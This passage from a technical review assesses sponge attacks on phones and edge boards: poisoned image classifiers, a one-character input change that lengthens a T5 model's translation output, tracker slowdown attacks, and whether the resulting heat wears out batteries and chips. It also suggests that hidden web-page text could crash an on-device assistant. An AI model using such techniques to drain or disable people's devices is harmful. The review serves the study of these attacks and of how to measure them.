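The logged currents also allow a direct comparison with the battery percentages. Current multiplied by time gives the charge that left the battery, which can be expressed as a share of 4,600 milliampere-hours:

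| Run on the newer phone | Battery use in the paper | Battery use calculated from the current |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, clean | 16% | 22.7% |
| MobileNetV3, λ = 1 | 17% | 22.9% |
| MobileNetV3, λ = 10 | 20% | 22.2% |
| MobileNetV3, λ = 20 | 21% | 23.5% |
| MobileNetV2, clean | 16% | 18.2% |
| MobileNetV2, λ = 10 | 20% | 18.4% |

The calculated battery use hardly differs between clean and poisoned versions of the same model. It differs most from the reported use for the clean MobileNetV3, the baseline for the paper's main result. If that run really used about 23% of the battery, most or all of the reported increase from 16 to 21% disappears.

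### A coarse gauge

A chip called a fuel gauge estimates how much energy a phone's battery still holds, and the phone displays the estimate as a whole percentage. Rounding can shift each reading by up to about a point, which could account for the increase from 16 to 17% but not for the one from 16 to 21%. The paper's baseline figure for the clean run also differs by a point between the text (15%) and the table (16%).

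The discharge rates come in coarse steps too. On the newer phone, most are close to 36, 40, 45 or 51% per hour. These match a loss of one percentage point every 100, 90, 80 or 70 seconds, so the phone seems to have timed each drop to the nearest ten seconds. The increase from 36 to 45% per hour is only two steps.

Two comparisons suggest that the 16% for the clean MobileNetV3 is too low. The clean MobileNetV2 also used 16%, although its run was 11 minutes shorter and used a fifth less energy according to the logs. Also, a phone that loses 36% per hour should lose about 24% in 40 minutes. One possible cause is that the battery indicator stays at 100% for a while after charging. That delay could vary between runs, depending on how long the phone was left on the charger.

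The logs can overstate energy use because the app took a reading after a fixed number of pictures rather than at fixed time intervals. When a phone alternates between fast, high-power stretches and slow, low-power ones, this method gives too much weight to the fast ones. Suppose half the pictures in an epoch take 10 seconds at 9 watts and the other half take 15 seconds at 4 watts. The true energy is 150 joules, but multiplying the average reading of 6.5 watts by 25 seconds gives 162.5 joules, which is 8% too much. An error of this size cannot fully explain why the logged charge for the clean MobileNetV3 is 42% higher than the battery reading.

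### Temperature and single runs

The poisoned MobileNetV3 drew more power but finished sooner, which is odd. When a phone is at its heat limit, an attack that makes each step use more energy should lengthen the run without changing the power. A higher clock speed would explain both results. The phone may have throttled less in the three poisoned runs because the room was cooler or the phone started cooler.

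Wang and colleagues recharged the phone between runs, and charging warms a battery. A run that started soon afterwards would have had less room to heat up. This remains a guess, because they report no temperatures or rest periods.

Temperature can affect power draw even without throttling. *AgentStop* (2026), a study of AI agents that run on consumer devices, monitored a MacBook while it ran a language model on a programming task. The graphics unit's power draw rose gradually, as did the temperatures of the processor, graphics unit and battery. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running models on people's own devices, therefore stores the temperature with every measurement and reports separate speeds for cool and warm phones.

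Throttling affected the first ten epochs less, because they lasted only about three minutes. In those epochs, the poisoned MobileNetV3 used 2% more energy than the clean one at λ = 1, 5% less at λ = 10 and 4% more at λ = 20. The poisoned MobileNetV2 drew the same power as the clean version but took 4% longer, so it used 4% more energy. A chip that skipped straight to the next non-zero number would behave this way, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence that this one does.

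The paper reports one run per setting, so we can't tell how much identical runs would have differed. The λ = 10 run was 4 to 5% faster than the λ = 1 run in both phases, though the stronger attack should, if anything, have made the model slower. This difference between two poisoned models is as large as the energy increase that would be attributed to an attack.

Carefully repeated runs can agree much more closely. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) ran a vision-language model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, in three long sessions without an attack. Each time, the Pi's processor began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes, and the model's speed fell by 23.8 to 24.3%.

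### What throttling did to the energy per epoch

The clean MobileNetV3 run also provides the direct test of throttling that was missing from the studies of busy phones. According to Wang and colleagues, a test on the newer phone had 100 epochs, so the later phase should have had 90. On that assumption, the phone behaved as follows:

| | First ten epochs | Later epochs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
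| Average power | 9.3 W | 6.3 W | −32% |
| Time per epoch | 19.5 s | 24.8 s | +27% |
| Energy per epoch | 182 J | 157 J | −14% |

Throttling made each epoch take 27% longer but use less energy. An epoch would have had to take more than 48% longer to use more energy than before. Throttling also slowed the other five runs on this phone and cut their energy per epoch by 10 to 15%. These results agree with the estimate from the iPhone and with the rule that slowing down saves energy until the chip drops well below its most efficient speed. They contradict the same paper's passage on throttling, if "power consumption" there means energy.

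The phone was probably throttling a little within the first ten epochs, so a comparison with a completely cool phone might give a larger saving.

This result assumes that the later phase had 90 epochs, an assumption that fails on the older phone. The first ten epochs of the clean MobileNetV3 took 40 seconds each on that phone. If the later phase had also contained 90 epochs, each would have taken 16 seconds, at lower power. A phone doesn't become two and a half times faster as it heats up, so the researchers must have run fewer epochs on the older phone. The battery percentages of the two phones therefore represent different amounts of work.

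### One extra character

The largest battery drain from an attack on a phone comes from a translation model. In *LLMEffiChecker*, the extended version of NMTSloth, Feng, Han and colleagues (2022) installed Google's T5 language model on a Samsung Galaxy S9+ with a 3,500 milliampere-hour battery. They inserted a single opening bracket before the word "size" in an English sentence about soldiers in Iraq, then had the phone process the original and altered sentences 300 times each. The original used less than 1% of the battery, and the altered one used 30%.

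Here the attack lengthened the output, so the phone did far more work. Thirty per cent of that battery is roughly 14,500 joules, or nearly 50 joules for each altered sentence. At a steady 4 watts, the phone would use that much energy in about an hour. That would be long enough for it to heat up and slow down, as other phones did under ordinary loads, but Feng and colleagues recorded only the remaining battery charge, not temperature, clock speed or damage.

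The factor is uncertain because "less than 1%" is below what the gauge can resolve. If the display hid the first three percentage points of both runs, the true figures would be 33% and up to 4%, and the factor could be as low as eight. Output length also makes a factor of 30 hard to explain. The common versions of T5 stop after 300 tokens by default, so output could grow thirtyfold only if it was normally ten tokens or fewer, but the sentence has 29 words. The test app may have used a higher limit or repeated earlier work for every new token. The team used only one sentence pair on the phone, but their tests on ordinary computers covered nine models and 1,000 sentences for each type of change.

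A factor of eight would still be far more than sponge poisoning achieved. Figures for ordinary use also suggest that long outputs are the bigger danger to a battery. *AgentStop* cites measurements of an iPhone 14 Pro using about 3 milliampere-hours per 100 tokens with a two-billion-parameter model. At that rate, an attack that forced a 10,000-token answer would use about 10% of the battery. The most draining poisoned classifier used twice as much, but only after 37 minutes of non-stop work.

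### Tests that stop short of a phone

Several other papers concern portable or battery-powered devices but tested their attacks on other hardware. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* used movement data from phone sensors to represent wearables, but ran its models on a desktop computer with a Core i7 processor and a large graphics card. Its energy figures are estimates from the program CodeCarbon. The models were so small that some readings appeared as zero, which the researchers attribute to the tool's limits. Heat might matter more on a wearable than on a phone, because a wearable has a tiny battery and sits against the skin, but a desktop test cannot show whether it does.

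*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) attacks spiking neural networks, which compute with brief pulses instead of continuous numbers. The researchers did not measure a chip, but estimated energy use by multiplying the number of operations by 23.6 picojoules, the energy per operation on Intel's Loihi-1 research chip. For a device that analyses one gesture per second around the clock, they calculate an extra drain of about 70 joules per day, or 7 watt-hours per year. The yearly total is less than half of what the newer phone's battery holds. The average extra power is less than a thousandth of a watt, too little to noticeably warm any device.

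Tests of attacks on real edge boards, which are small computers for robots and vehicles, have mostly measured processing time. Some of these attacks target the software that follows objects from one camera frame to the next. Gu and colleagues report that on a Jetson AGX Orin, the SlowTrack attack raised the number of objects in the tracker's memory from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracking time per frame from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds. It also cut the tracker's accuracy score from 57 to 1, so the attack would be easy to notice.

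TrackFlood, an attack from 2026, lengthened the total time per frame by 9 to 47% when its changes to the image were small, and the system still met its 33-millisecond deadline every time. With changes four times as large, the time grew by a factor of up to 13.5, and the system missed every deadline. In both cases, the extra load fell entirely on the tracker, not the detector. Longer processing would give a board that idles between frames less time to cool, but Gu and colleagues report only times and accuracy for both attacks, not temperatures.

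Attacks on object detectors may also depend heavily on the device. EVADE, a re-evaluation by Monteuuis and colleagues, examined four attacks that create phantom boxes. The team timed the box-comparison step on seven hardware platforms, using made-up numbers of boxes. On a graphics processor, that step would delay the answer by less than a tenth of a second for any number of boxes the detector could produce. On an ordinary processor, the delay could be two seconds for an older detector and less than half a second for a newer one. Attacks built for one version or size of the detector also failed on others.

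*Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) deliberately introduced errors while a Jetson Nano board detected objects or followed a lane, and logged the board's power and temperature. The test was not an energy attack. Power stayed at about 5.2 watts, and the processor warmed by about 6 °C, to 39 °C, well below its throttling point.

For the attacks themselves, the record is as follows:

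| Attack test | Hardware | Measured | Temperature | Throttling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two phones | Battery, current, voltage, time | No | Only through falling power and speed |
| Feng and colleagues | One phone | Battery | No | No |
| *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* | Desktop computer | Estimated energy, time, accuracy | No | No |
| *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* | Calculated for a research chip | Number of operations | No | No |
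| SlowTrack and TrackFlood, in Gu and colleagues | Edge board | Time, accuracy | None given | None given |

None of these tests reports a permanent hardware failure, and none ran long enough to measure a failure rate. The evidence that the attacks make phones hotter is indirect. The attacks keep a phone busy, and busy phones get hot.

### How to measure energy on a phone

An external power meter is the most accurate way to measure a phone's energy use. According to *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, using one usually means opening the phone and bypassing its battery, which changes how the phone heats up. A heat study using this setup would therefore not accurately show how an unmodified phone heats up.

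The alternative is to read current and voltage through Android's BatteryManager interface, which any app can use. Wang and colleagues did this too, partly because Google has blocked apps from more detailed data since 2018. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* differs in its controls. It repeated each test 30 times on a Galaxy S25 Ultra, with ten readings per second. It also measured the idle phone for two hours with the screen on and subtracted the average power from the results. It controlled the phone wirelessly, because a USB cable would have charged the battery during the test, and kept the battery between 80 and 100% full, because the voltage drops as the battery empties.

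The displayed battery percentage is a poor substitute for such readings. *Millie 2* (2026), a study of very large language models on phones, used a phone that reports its charge in steps of five points. On that phone, the increase from 16 to 21% would have appeared as a single step, and the one from 16 to 20% might not have appeared at all.

Gu and colleagues recommend that papers on these attacks report a count of the work done, such as the number of operations or tokens, alongside the measured time. They list a device's temperature among the factors that can change the time even when the work stays the same. For a poisoned classifier, the equivalent count would be the number of non-zero activations per picture. If that count rose but energy use did not, it would suggest that the phone's chip saves little energy when activations are zero, whereas an unchanged count would mean that the attack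 itself had failed.

Smaller effects take more repeats to confirm. In the later epochs, the energy used by the three poisoned MobileNetV3 runs had a standard deviation of about 3%. If identical runs varied as much, a handful of runs of each model would be enough to confirm a 10% increase in energy by the usual statistical standards. Confirming a 2% increase, about the increase logged for the strongest attack, would take roughly 40 runs of each model.

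## What heat and heavy drain do to chips, batteries and software

Wang and colleagues' test runs lasted 30 to 40 minutes on the newer phone, which is far too short to wear out a component. A longer attack could do more, but how much depends on the kind of failure:

| Failure | Usual timescale | Main causes | Could an attack lasting hours cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline | Milliseconds | A slow answer | Yes |
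| Crash or forced shutdown | Minutes | Software faults, low battery voltage | Yes |
| Worn battery | Months | Charging cycles, heat | Normally only a tiny part of the wear |
| Worn-out chip | Years | Heat, voltage, current, temperature swings | Very unlikely |

Of these four, only worn batteries and worn chips count towards the failure rate in premise 3.

### Missed deadlines in other apps

Heat from an attack can also harm apps the attacker did not target. Suppose a camera filter needs 20 of the 33 milliseconds available for each frame when the chip runs at full speed, and its speed depends entirely on the chip's clock. If heat slows the clock below about 61% of full speed, the filter starts to miss deadlines.

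In the tests under ordinary loads, the iPhone 17 Pro settled at about half its full speed, the iPhone 16 Pro at 58% and the Galaxy S24 Ultra at 85%. After a long attack on, say, a chatbot, the filter would miss every deadline on either iPhone but still meet them on the Galaxy.

### Crashes that heat only partly explains

*HybridInfer* (Koul, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to answer each question on the phone, on a nearby computer or in the cloud. The phone, a Samsung Galaxy S25+, ran a three-billion-parameter Llama model on its graphics unit. When the phone had to answer every question itself, the app crashed or the operating system killed it after roughly 4 to 12 questions in a row.

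The crash logs recorded software faults: errors in compiling code for the graphics unit, a driver library that sometimes failed to load, and failures while the model was processing long prompts. In one run, the phone's thermal headroom rose into the range for severe throttling before the app failed after 12 questions. But the same faults also occurred at a headroom of about 0.6, when the phone's surface was not hot enough for throttling.

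Koul also restarted the app before every question and let the phone cool briefly in between. Short and medium prompts then ran reliably, in roughly 8 to 55 seconds. Long prompts hung in 22 of 40 attempts, meaning the app stayed open but did not finish its answer within four minutes.

The phone may have been hotter in these tests than its surface sensor showed. Koul notes that the sensor reading recovered within one or two minutes while the processor stayed hot for much longer, although in the simple thermal model used earlier, the chip cools first. Leftover heat would also have affected the short prompts, but those ran reliably, so prompt length explains the hangs better than temperature does.

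Heat may still have contributed to the crashes. A version of the system that sent most questions elsewhere also crashed occasionally when it used the phone's own model while the phone was warm. In a continuous run, the temperature and the number of questions rise together, so the crashes alone don't show how much each contributed. Cooling the phone with a fan during a long series of questions would help separate the two effects. The driver crashes that Shumailov and colleagues reported leave the same uncertainty.

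Koul tested one phone model, mainly with one software package, and did not attack the phone. Other phones have kept going for longer. The Galaxy S24 Ultra wrote its essay 20 times in a row, and the iPhone 17 Pro trained a model for up to seven hours. An attacker who wanted to exploit faults like the ones Koul found might not need heat. If an assistant reads web pages, a page with enough hidden text could make the prompt too long for the app to handle.

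### When a battery cannot supply a peak

A phone can shut down while its battery still holds charge. A battery's materials resist the flow of current, so its voltage drops when the phone draws more:

V = V₀ − I × R

V₀ is the battery's voltage at rest, I is the current and R is the internal resistance. Engineers often use the related term impedance, which also covers changing currents. The phone's electronics need at least a voltage V_min, so the most power the battery can deliver is

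P_peak = V_min × (V₀ − V_min) / R

Doubling the resistance halves the available peak power. A low charge also reduces it, because V₀ falls as the battery empties. The following table uses illustrative values and a minimum of 3.1 volts:

| Battery | Voltage at rest | Internal resistance | Highest power it can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, full | 4.2 volts | 0.1 ohms | 34 watts |
| New, nearly empty | 3.6 volts | 0.1 ohms | 15.5 watts |
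| Worn, full | 4.2 volts | 0.2 ohms | 17 watts |
| Worn, nearly empty | 3.6 volts | 0.2 ohms | 7.8 watts |
| Worn, nearly empty, cold | 3.6 volts | 0.4 ohms | 3.9 watts |

A phone that briefly draws 10 watts would work with the first three batteries and shut down with the other two. A single short peak is enough to pull the voltage down, whatever the average power.

An attack that adds steps makes such a shutdown more likely by emptying the battery sooner. One that removes zeros could also raise the power peaks if the chip draws more power for denser work. In the short term, however, warming the phone helps the battery supply a peak, because a warm battery has a lower internal resistance than a cold one.

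### How Apple came to cap peak performance

In autumn 2016, Apple customers reported that their iPhones were switching off without warning. According to written answers that Apple Canada (2018) sent to a parliamentary committee, a small number of iPhone 6s batteries contained a part that had been exposed to air for too long before assembly. But other iPhones shut down too. Apple Canada explained that a battery's impedance rises with chemical age, at low charge and in the cold, and that cold or a low charge raises it more in an old battery.

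Jacqueline Famulak, who managed legal and government affairs at Apple Canada, told the committee that an iPhone turns itself off to protect its electronics from low voltage when the battery cannot meet demand. Fortune (2018) gives the example of a phone with 20% of its charge left and several apps running.

In January 2017, Apple released iOS 10.2.1, which reduced iPhones' demand for power. According to MacRumors' *What to Know About Apple Slowing Down iPhones to Prevent Unexpected Shutdowns* (2018), the software checks the phone's internal temperature, battery percentage and battery impedance, and if necessary limits the maximum performance of components such as the processor and graphics unit. Apple Canada reports that unexpected shutdowns fell by more than 80% on the iPhone 6s and by more than 70% on the iPhone 6. The older iPhone 5s did not have these shutdowns because its components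 had different power needs.

Apple's note on the update mentioned better power management during peak workloads but not slower phones. John Poole, the founder of the company behind the speed test Geekbench, told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology (2018) that users had begun to complain about slow phones and low scores around September 2017. His company could not reproduce the slowdown in its laboratory. Then a Reddit user reported that a new battery had made a slow iPhone fast again.

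Poole's company examined about 120,000 results from users' phones. Under iOS 10.2.0, the scores clustered around a single average. Poole's slides show four additional, smaller clusters at lower scores under iOS 10.2.1. Such clusters would be expected if the software held affected phones at a few fixed performance levels. Poole told the committee that the slowdown varied with the battery's ability to supply power rather than the phone's age, and that it was not planned obsolescence.

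Phones still use performance caps. Apple's support text for the iPhone 11 and later, reposted by beSpacific, describes an always-on system that automatically adjusts performance to the phone's power needs in real time. iDownloadBlog's *How to understand iPhone battery health and manage CPU throttling* explains that on phones where the cap is a separate setting, users see a message that the battery was "unable to deliver the necessary peak power". They can switch this cap off, at the risk of another shutdown.

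Like thermal throttling, these caps can make a drained phone answer more slowly, because a chip with capped power has to run at a lower clock speed. A poisoned model could therefore run at normal speed on a new phone and slowly on an old one, even if both were cool. A fair latency test has to account for the battery's charge, age and temperature.

The battery and heat limits may affect different answers. In the example, the worn and nearly empty battery can deliver 7.8 watts, while a phone at its surface heat limit can sustain only 4.2 watts. The battery would slow the first seconds of work on a cool phone, when the chip would otherwise run fastest. Once heat has reduced the power to 4.2 watts, the battery's limit might no longer matter, unless short peaks still went well above that average.

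### How a battery wears out

A lithium-ion battery moves lithium ions between two electrodes. Unwanted reactions slowly build up a film on one electrode, and heat speeds up these reactions. The film traps lithium, which reduces the battery's capacity, and makes it harder for the remaining ions to pass, which raises the resistance. Charging and discharging also make the electrode materials swell and shrink, which can crack the film and expose fresh material to react.

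A charge cycle means using one full battery's worth of energy, whether in one go or over several days. Apple's *Battery Service and Recycling* says that batteries should keep 80% of their capacity under ideal conditions after 500 cycles in the iPhone 14 and earlier models, and after 1,000 cycles in the iPhone 15. Spread evenly, this is a loss of 0.04% per cycle for the older models and 0.02% for the iPhone 15. At one full charge a day, the battery would reach 80% after about 16 months in the older models and 33 months in the iPhone 15.

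An attack that ran whenever the phone had charge would wear out the battery much sooner. Geyko and colleagues' training emptied an iPhone's battery in 3 hours and 38 minutes. If recharging took two hours, the phone could go through about four cycles a day and reach 500 cycles in about four months, or 1,000 in eight. Ten hours of this attack, though, would use fewer than two cycles and reduce the battery's capacity by less than 0.1%. Even if heat made every cycle five times as damaging, the loss would be under 0.5%, too little for a user to notice.

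Most of this wear would come from keeping the phone busy, whether or not an attacker caused the activity. 500 battery cycles would take about 1,390 hours of running the clean MobileNetV3 and 1,110 hours of running the most heavily poisoned version, at the discharge rates from Wang and colleagues' battery readings. Their logged currents suggest an even smaller difference.

Heat adds to the wear from cycling. Apple's *Charge and maintain your iPhone battery* says using or charging a phone in air warmer than 35 °C can permanently shorten the battery's life. Apple's *Maximising Battery Life and Lifespan* warns that charging in such heat can do further damage. In the simple thermal model, a phone that draws 1.6 watts in 35 °C air gets as warm as one that draws 4.2 watts in a 22 °C room. A long attack indoors could therefore warm a battery about as much as light use on a very hot day.

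A phone that is plugged in may hardly use its battery, which saves some charge cycles, but the battery stays warm and full. Apple designs its phones to spend less time fully charged, because this helps the battery last longer. They may also stop charging at 80% if the battery gets too warm.

A worn battery also makes the next attack more effective. At 80% of its original capacity, it needs 25% more cycles to deliver the same energy, and its higher resistance wastes more energy as heat. A phone using 6 watts from a 3.7-volt battery draws about 1.6 amperes. The battery loses I² × R as heat, which is about 0.26 watts at a resistance of 0.1 ohms and 0.53 watts at 0.2 ohms. In the simple model, the extra heat warms the case by a little over 1 °C.

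### The malware that deformed a phone

Constant load has damaged at least one phone within days. In December 2017, Kaspersky Lab (2017) announced that it had discovered Loapi, a malicious Android app. According to *Jack of all trades*, the company's technical report on Securelist, Loapi spread through advertisements and was mostly disguised as antivirus software or adult content. Once installed, it repeatedly requested administrator rights until the user agreed.

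Loapi could show advertisements, send text messages, sign the user up for paid services and route other people's traffic through the phone. It also used the phone to mine the cryptocurrency Monero, doing long calculations in return for coins. In one 24-hour experiment, its advertising and web-browsing modules tried to open about 28,000 different web addresses.

The researchers left Loapi running on a test phone, and after two days the battery had bulged and pushed the phone's cover out of shape. They blamed the constant load from the mining and the traffic. A lithium-ion battery bulges when reactions inside it produce gas, and heat speeds up those reactions.

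The case shows that heavy load can ruin a battery in much less than the usual months, but not how often this happens. Securelist gives no temperatures and names neither the phone nor the age of its battery, which may already have been in poor condition. There was no second phone running a harmless load for comparison. Charging may have contributed. Even at an average of 2 watts, two days of work take about 350 kilojoules, roughly six times what a typical phone battery holds. The phone must have spent much of that time on a charger, unless its average load was lower than "constant load" suggests.

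Loapi didn't use a neural network, but a network that drew as much power and produced as much heat would affect the battery in the same way. Malware can sustain that load by mining all day in the background, while a poisoned model uses energy only when an app runs it. iOS may also keep that app from using the GPU in the background. A poisoned model could match Loapi's two days of load only in an app that already ran almost constantly.

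### How a chip wears out

Chips age through several processes, and each responds differently to heat, voltage and current.

In electromigration, electrons flowing through a chip's thin metal wires push metal atoms along with them, leaving gaps in some places and building up metal in others. A gap can eventually break the wire, and a build-up can touch the wire next to it. The process needs a high current through a small cross-section, and heat speeds it up because warm atoms move more easily. In Black's equation, the standard model, a wire's life typically falls with the square of the current density. An attack that raised the current in a chip's supply wires by 20% would make them wear 44% faster while it ran, if the temperature stayed the same.

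Transistors also slow down with age. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate, the part that controls it, passes a threshold. Over time, charge gets trapped in or near the thin insulating layer beneath the gate and shifts this threshold, which delays switching. Steady voltage and heat drive one form of this aging, called bias temperature instability. In another form, fast-moving electrons damage the insulator while the transistor switches. This damage depends strongly on voltage and on how often the transistor switches, so removing zeros could increase it.

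Drift slows as it builds up. In a common description of bias temperature instability, the drift grows with roughly the sixth root of time, so running a chip for twice as long increases it by only 12%. Part of the drift also disappears when the voltage is off. Designers leave a margin in the clock speed and voltage so that an aged chip still works.

The transistor's insulating layer can eventually fail completely. It is only a few nanometres thick, and the voltage across it slowly creates defects. When enough of them line up, current leaks through and the transistor may stop working. Heat speeds this up, but voltage matters most. An attacker using inputs or a poisoned model can at most keep the chip at its highest normal voltage for longer, until throttling lowers it.

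All of these processes take far longer than a single attack lasts. Suppose a chip would wear out after five years of ordinary load, or about 43,800 hours, and an attack makes it age ten times as fast. A ten-hour attack would then use up 100 hours of the chip's life, or about 0.2%. If the attack ran for ten hours every day, the chip would wear out in a little over a year. The factor of ten is deliberately severe, and the 15 °C figure, which comes next, is an attempt to estimate the true factor.

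### Damage from repeated heating and cooling

Solder joints connect the chip to the circuit board. Silicon, solder and board expand by different amounts when they warm up, so every rise and fall in temperature bends the joints slightly. After enough repetitions they crack. Engineers describe this with the Coffin-Manson relationship:

N = C × (Δε)^(−n)

N is the number of cycles until failure, Δε is the permanent stretching in each cycle, and C and n are constants that depend on the material. If n is 2, halving the stretching makes the joint last four times as many cycles. The steady temperature does not appear in the formula.

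An article in the trade magazine Electronics Cooling argues that engineers pay too much attention to steady temperature and too little to temperature swings. In one of its examples, a less suitable solder led to failure up to 3.7 times sooner than a better one under swings of 80 °C. The example comes from power electronics rather than phones, and the figure does not measure how much the swings themselves shorten a device's life. The article also promotes thermal pads made by the company Carbice as a solution.

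Uneven heat can also do damage. According to Electronics Cooling, a solder bump with a temperature gradient of 0.29 °C per micrometre lasted a tenth as long as one with a gradient of 0.11 °C per micrometre. A phone chip with a 20 °C difference between two points 5 millimetres apart has an average gradient of only 0.004 °C per micrometre, although the gradient can be steeper at small hotspots.

Switching the load on and off would strain the joints more than a steady attack, which causes only one large temperature swing as the phone heats up and later cools down. In the earlier two-stage thermal model, a 6-watt load that ran for 30 seconds and then paused for 30 would make the chip's temperature swing by about 47 °C every minute. Ten hours of this would produce 600 swings, as many as starting a demanding app 20 times a day for a month. The phone would average only 3 watts, so its surface would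 stay below the limit. These figures are calculated, and the attacks tested on phones did not use this pattern.

Years of temperature swings can slow a phone before anything breaks. Electronics Cooling reports that the failures in the solder test were often a loss of heat flow, which left the device unable to stay within its temperature limits at normal power. The soft materials that carry heat away from a chip can also dry out or be squeezed out of place. In the two-stage model, if this increased the gap between chip and case temperature from 8 to 10 °C per watt, the chip would run 12 °C hotter at 6 watts and throttle sooner under the same load.

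## Does a 15 °C rise double the failure rate?

Both sponge papers take the 15 °C figure from the same 2003 conference paper about hard disks. Shumailov and colleagues attribute it to "Anderson et al.", meaning Dave Anderson of the disk-drive maker Seagate, not their own co-author Ross Anderson.

### From a disk-drive forecast to a claim about components

In *More than an interface*, Anderson, Dykes and Riedel (2003) compare the cheap disk drives in personal computers with the expensive ones in company servers. In a short passage on temperature, they write that a 15 °C rise "is expected to increase the failure rate by a factor of two".

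Their chart comes from a technology paper that Gerry Cole wrote for Seagate in 2000, not from their own measurements. Brooker (2012) reports in *The benefits of having data* that Cole's test drives all ran at 42 °C, and that Cole calculated the failure rates at other temperatures with the Arrhenius equation, a formula for how heat speeds up chemical reactions. The doubling is therefore a prediction of the equation, and nobody in this chain of citations had counted failures at two temperatures 15 °C apart.

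Even the temperature rise needed to double the failure rate is uncertain. *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population*, a 2007 study of Google's disks by Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso, cites Cole for a near doubling over 15 °C. It also reports that in Cole's models the mean time between failures can fall by as much as half between 30 and 40 °C, which would double the failure rate over 10 °C.

The wording changed as the figure passed from one paper to the next:

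| | Anderson and colleagues | Shumailov and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fails | Disk drives | Components | Not specified |
| What gets warmer | The air around the drive | Hardware | Hardware |
| How certain it is | "Expected" | Stated as fact | "Can sometimes" happen |
| Size of the effect | Twofold | Twofold | "A sharp increase" |

A hard disk has a motor that spins its platters thousands of times a minute, while a read/write head hovers just above the surface. Stray particles can make the head crash. A phone stores its data on flash memory chips, which have none of these parts, so even a correct figure for disks might be wrong for phones.

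Warmer air heats all parts of a drive by roughly the same amount, but an attack heats a phone unevenly from the inside. In the simple thermal model used earlier, an extra 1.2 watts makes the chip about 15 °C warmer but the case only 6 °C warmer. The battery and screen therefore warm much less than the chip does.

Anderson and colleagues were also thinking of heat that lasts for years, as in a rack packed with drives. They estimate that running a drive around the clock instead of 2,400 hours a year would almost double its failure rate. By their figures, the time a device spends switched on can affect its failure rate about as much as a 15 °C rise.

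The version that Wang and colleagues give is harder to test, because "sharp" has no number attached.

### The Arrhenius equation

Many failures begin with atoms or molecules moving or reacting where they should not. To do so, they need a minimum amount of energy, called the activation energy. Heat gives more of them enough energy, so the process speeds up:

rate = A × e^(−E_a / kT)

A is a constant for the process, and E_a is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV). k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. T is the absolute temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15.

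To compare two temperatures, divide one rate by the other. A cancels out, leaving what engineers call the acceleration factor:

AF = e^((E_a / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

If a chip warms from 60 to 75 °C (333.15 to 348.15 K), a process with an activation energy of 0.7 eV runs about 2.9 times as fast. The difference between 1/333.15 and 1/348.15 is 0.0001293. Multiplying that by E_a / k, which is about 8,120, gives 1.05, and e^1.05 is about 2.9.

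The equation can also be solved for the activation energy that would make a doubling true:

E_a = k × ln 2 / (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

For a 15 °C rise to double the rate, the activation energy must be 0.37 eV from 25 to 40 °C and 0.46 eV from 60 to 75 °C. A process that doubles its speed over the cooler range speeds up by 75% over the warmer one. The rule "15 °C doubles the rate" therefore cannot hold at every temperature, even for a single process that follows the Arrhenius equation perfectly.

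The factor varies still more between processes:

| Activation energy | 25 to 40 °C | 60 to 75 °C | 85 to 100 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 eV | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 eV | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 eV | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

A factor of two is well within this range, so it is a reasonable guess for some processes. For others it is too low.

A whole phone can fail in many ways, and some of them have little to do with steady heat. The factor for the phone is an average of the factors for each kind of failure, weighted by how common each one is at the lower temperature. Suppose 10% of failures come from a process with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, and the other 90% come from causes such as drops and water. A rise from 60 to 75 °C then multiplies the total failure rate by

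0.1 × 2.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.19

which is an increase of 19%. If half of all failures came from the heat-driven process, the total would rise by 93%. Without knowing why phones of a given model fail, one cannot calculate the multiplier.

### The dispute over the 10 °C rule

Engineers have argued for decades about a similar rule, that every 10 °C rise in temperature halves the life of electronics. Halving the life doubles the failure rate if that rate stays constant over time.

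Ross Wilcoxon explains the rule's origin in a 2017 article in Electronics Cooling. Many failure processes have reported activation energies of about 0.6 to 1 eV. At 0.8 eV, a rise of 10 °C roughly doubles the failure rate between 75 and 125 °C. The rule is less accurate at cooler temperatures, where a rise from 25 to 35 °C speeds up the same process by a factor of 2.7.

MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook first published in 1965, popularised this way of predicting reliability. In the oldest such rule of thumb that Wilcoxon has seen, from a 1968 proposal by Collins Radio, a rise of 15 °C, not 10 °C, halves life. This rule for electronics predates the Seagate paper by 35 years. It would have suited the claim about "components" better than a paper on disks, although it came from the same disputed handbook.

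The Collins proposal also estimated that cycling between the lowest and highest temperatures of the environment cut life by a factor of eight. Under its 15 °C rule, a steady temperature would have to be 45 °C higher to shorten life as much.

Michael Osterman argued against the 10 °C rule in Electronics Cooling in 2001. The equation behind the rule suits processes such as corrosion, metal migration and the breakdown of insulating layers, but not cracks from repeated heating and cooling or electrical contacts that loosen over time. Osterman argues that such faults in the assembled product often appear well before the chips wear out. A finished circuit board could not survive the tests that manufacturers use to estimate how long chips last.

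Many early failures begin in the factory. Workers who handle a chip badly can damage it with static electricity, and contamination can cause corrosion later. Osterman writes that such failures depend more on the training of the person assembling the board than on the steady temperature.

In 1996, the US Army told its staff to keep the handbook out of requests for proposals because its predictions could be misleading. The Air Force laboratory that prepared the handbook said it "is not intended to predict field reliability".

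The equation is much better suited to comparing a hot phone with a cooler one than to predicting when either will fail. Osterman also objects that at 60 °C, an error of 0.1 eV in the activation energy changes the predicted lifetime by a factor of more than 30. This is correct if A is fixed and the equation has to give a lifetime in years. But most of the error cancels out in a comparison of two temperatures. Between 60 and 75 °C, a 0.1 eV error changes the acceleration factor by only 16%.

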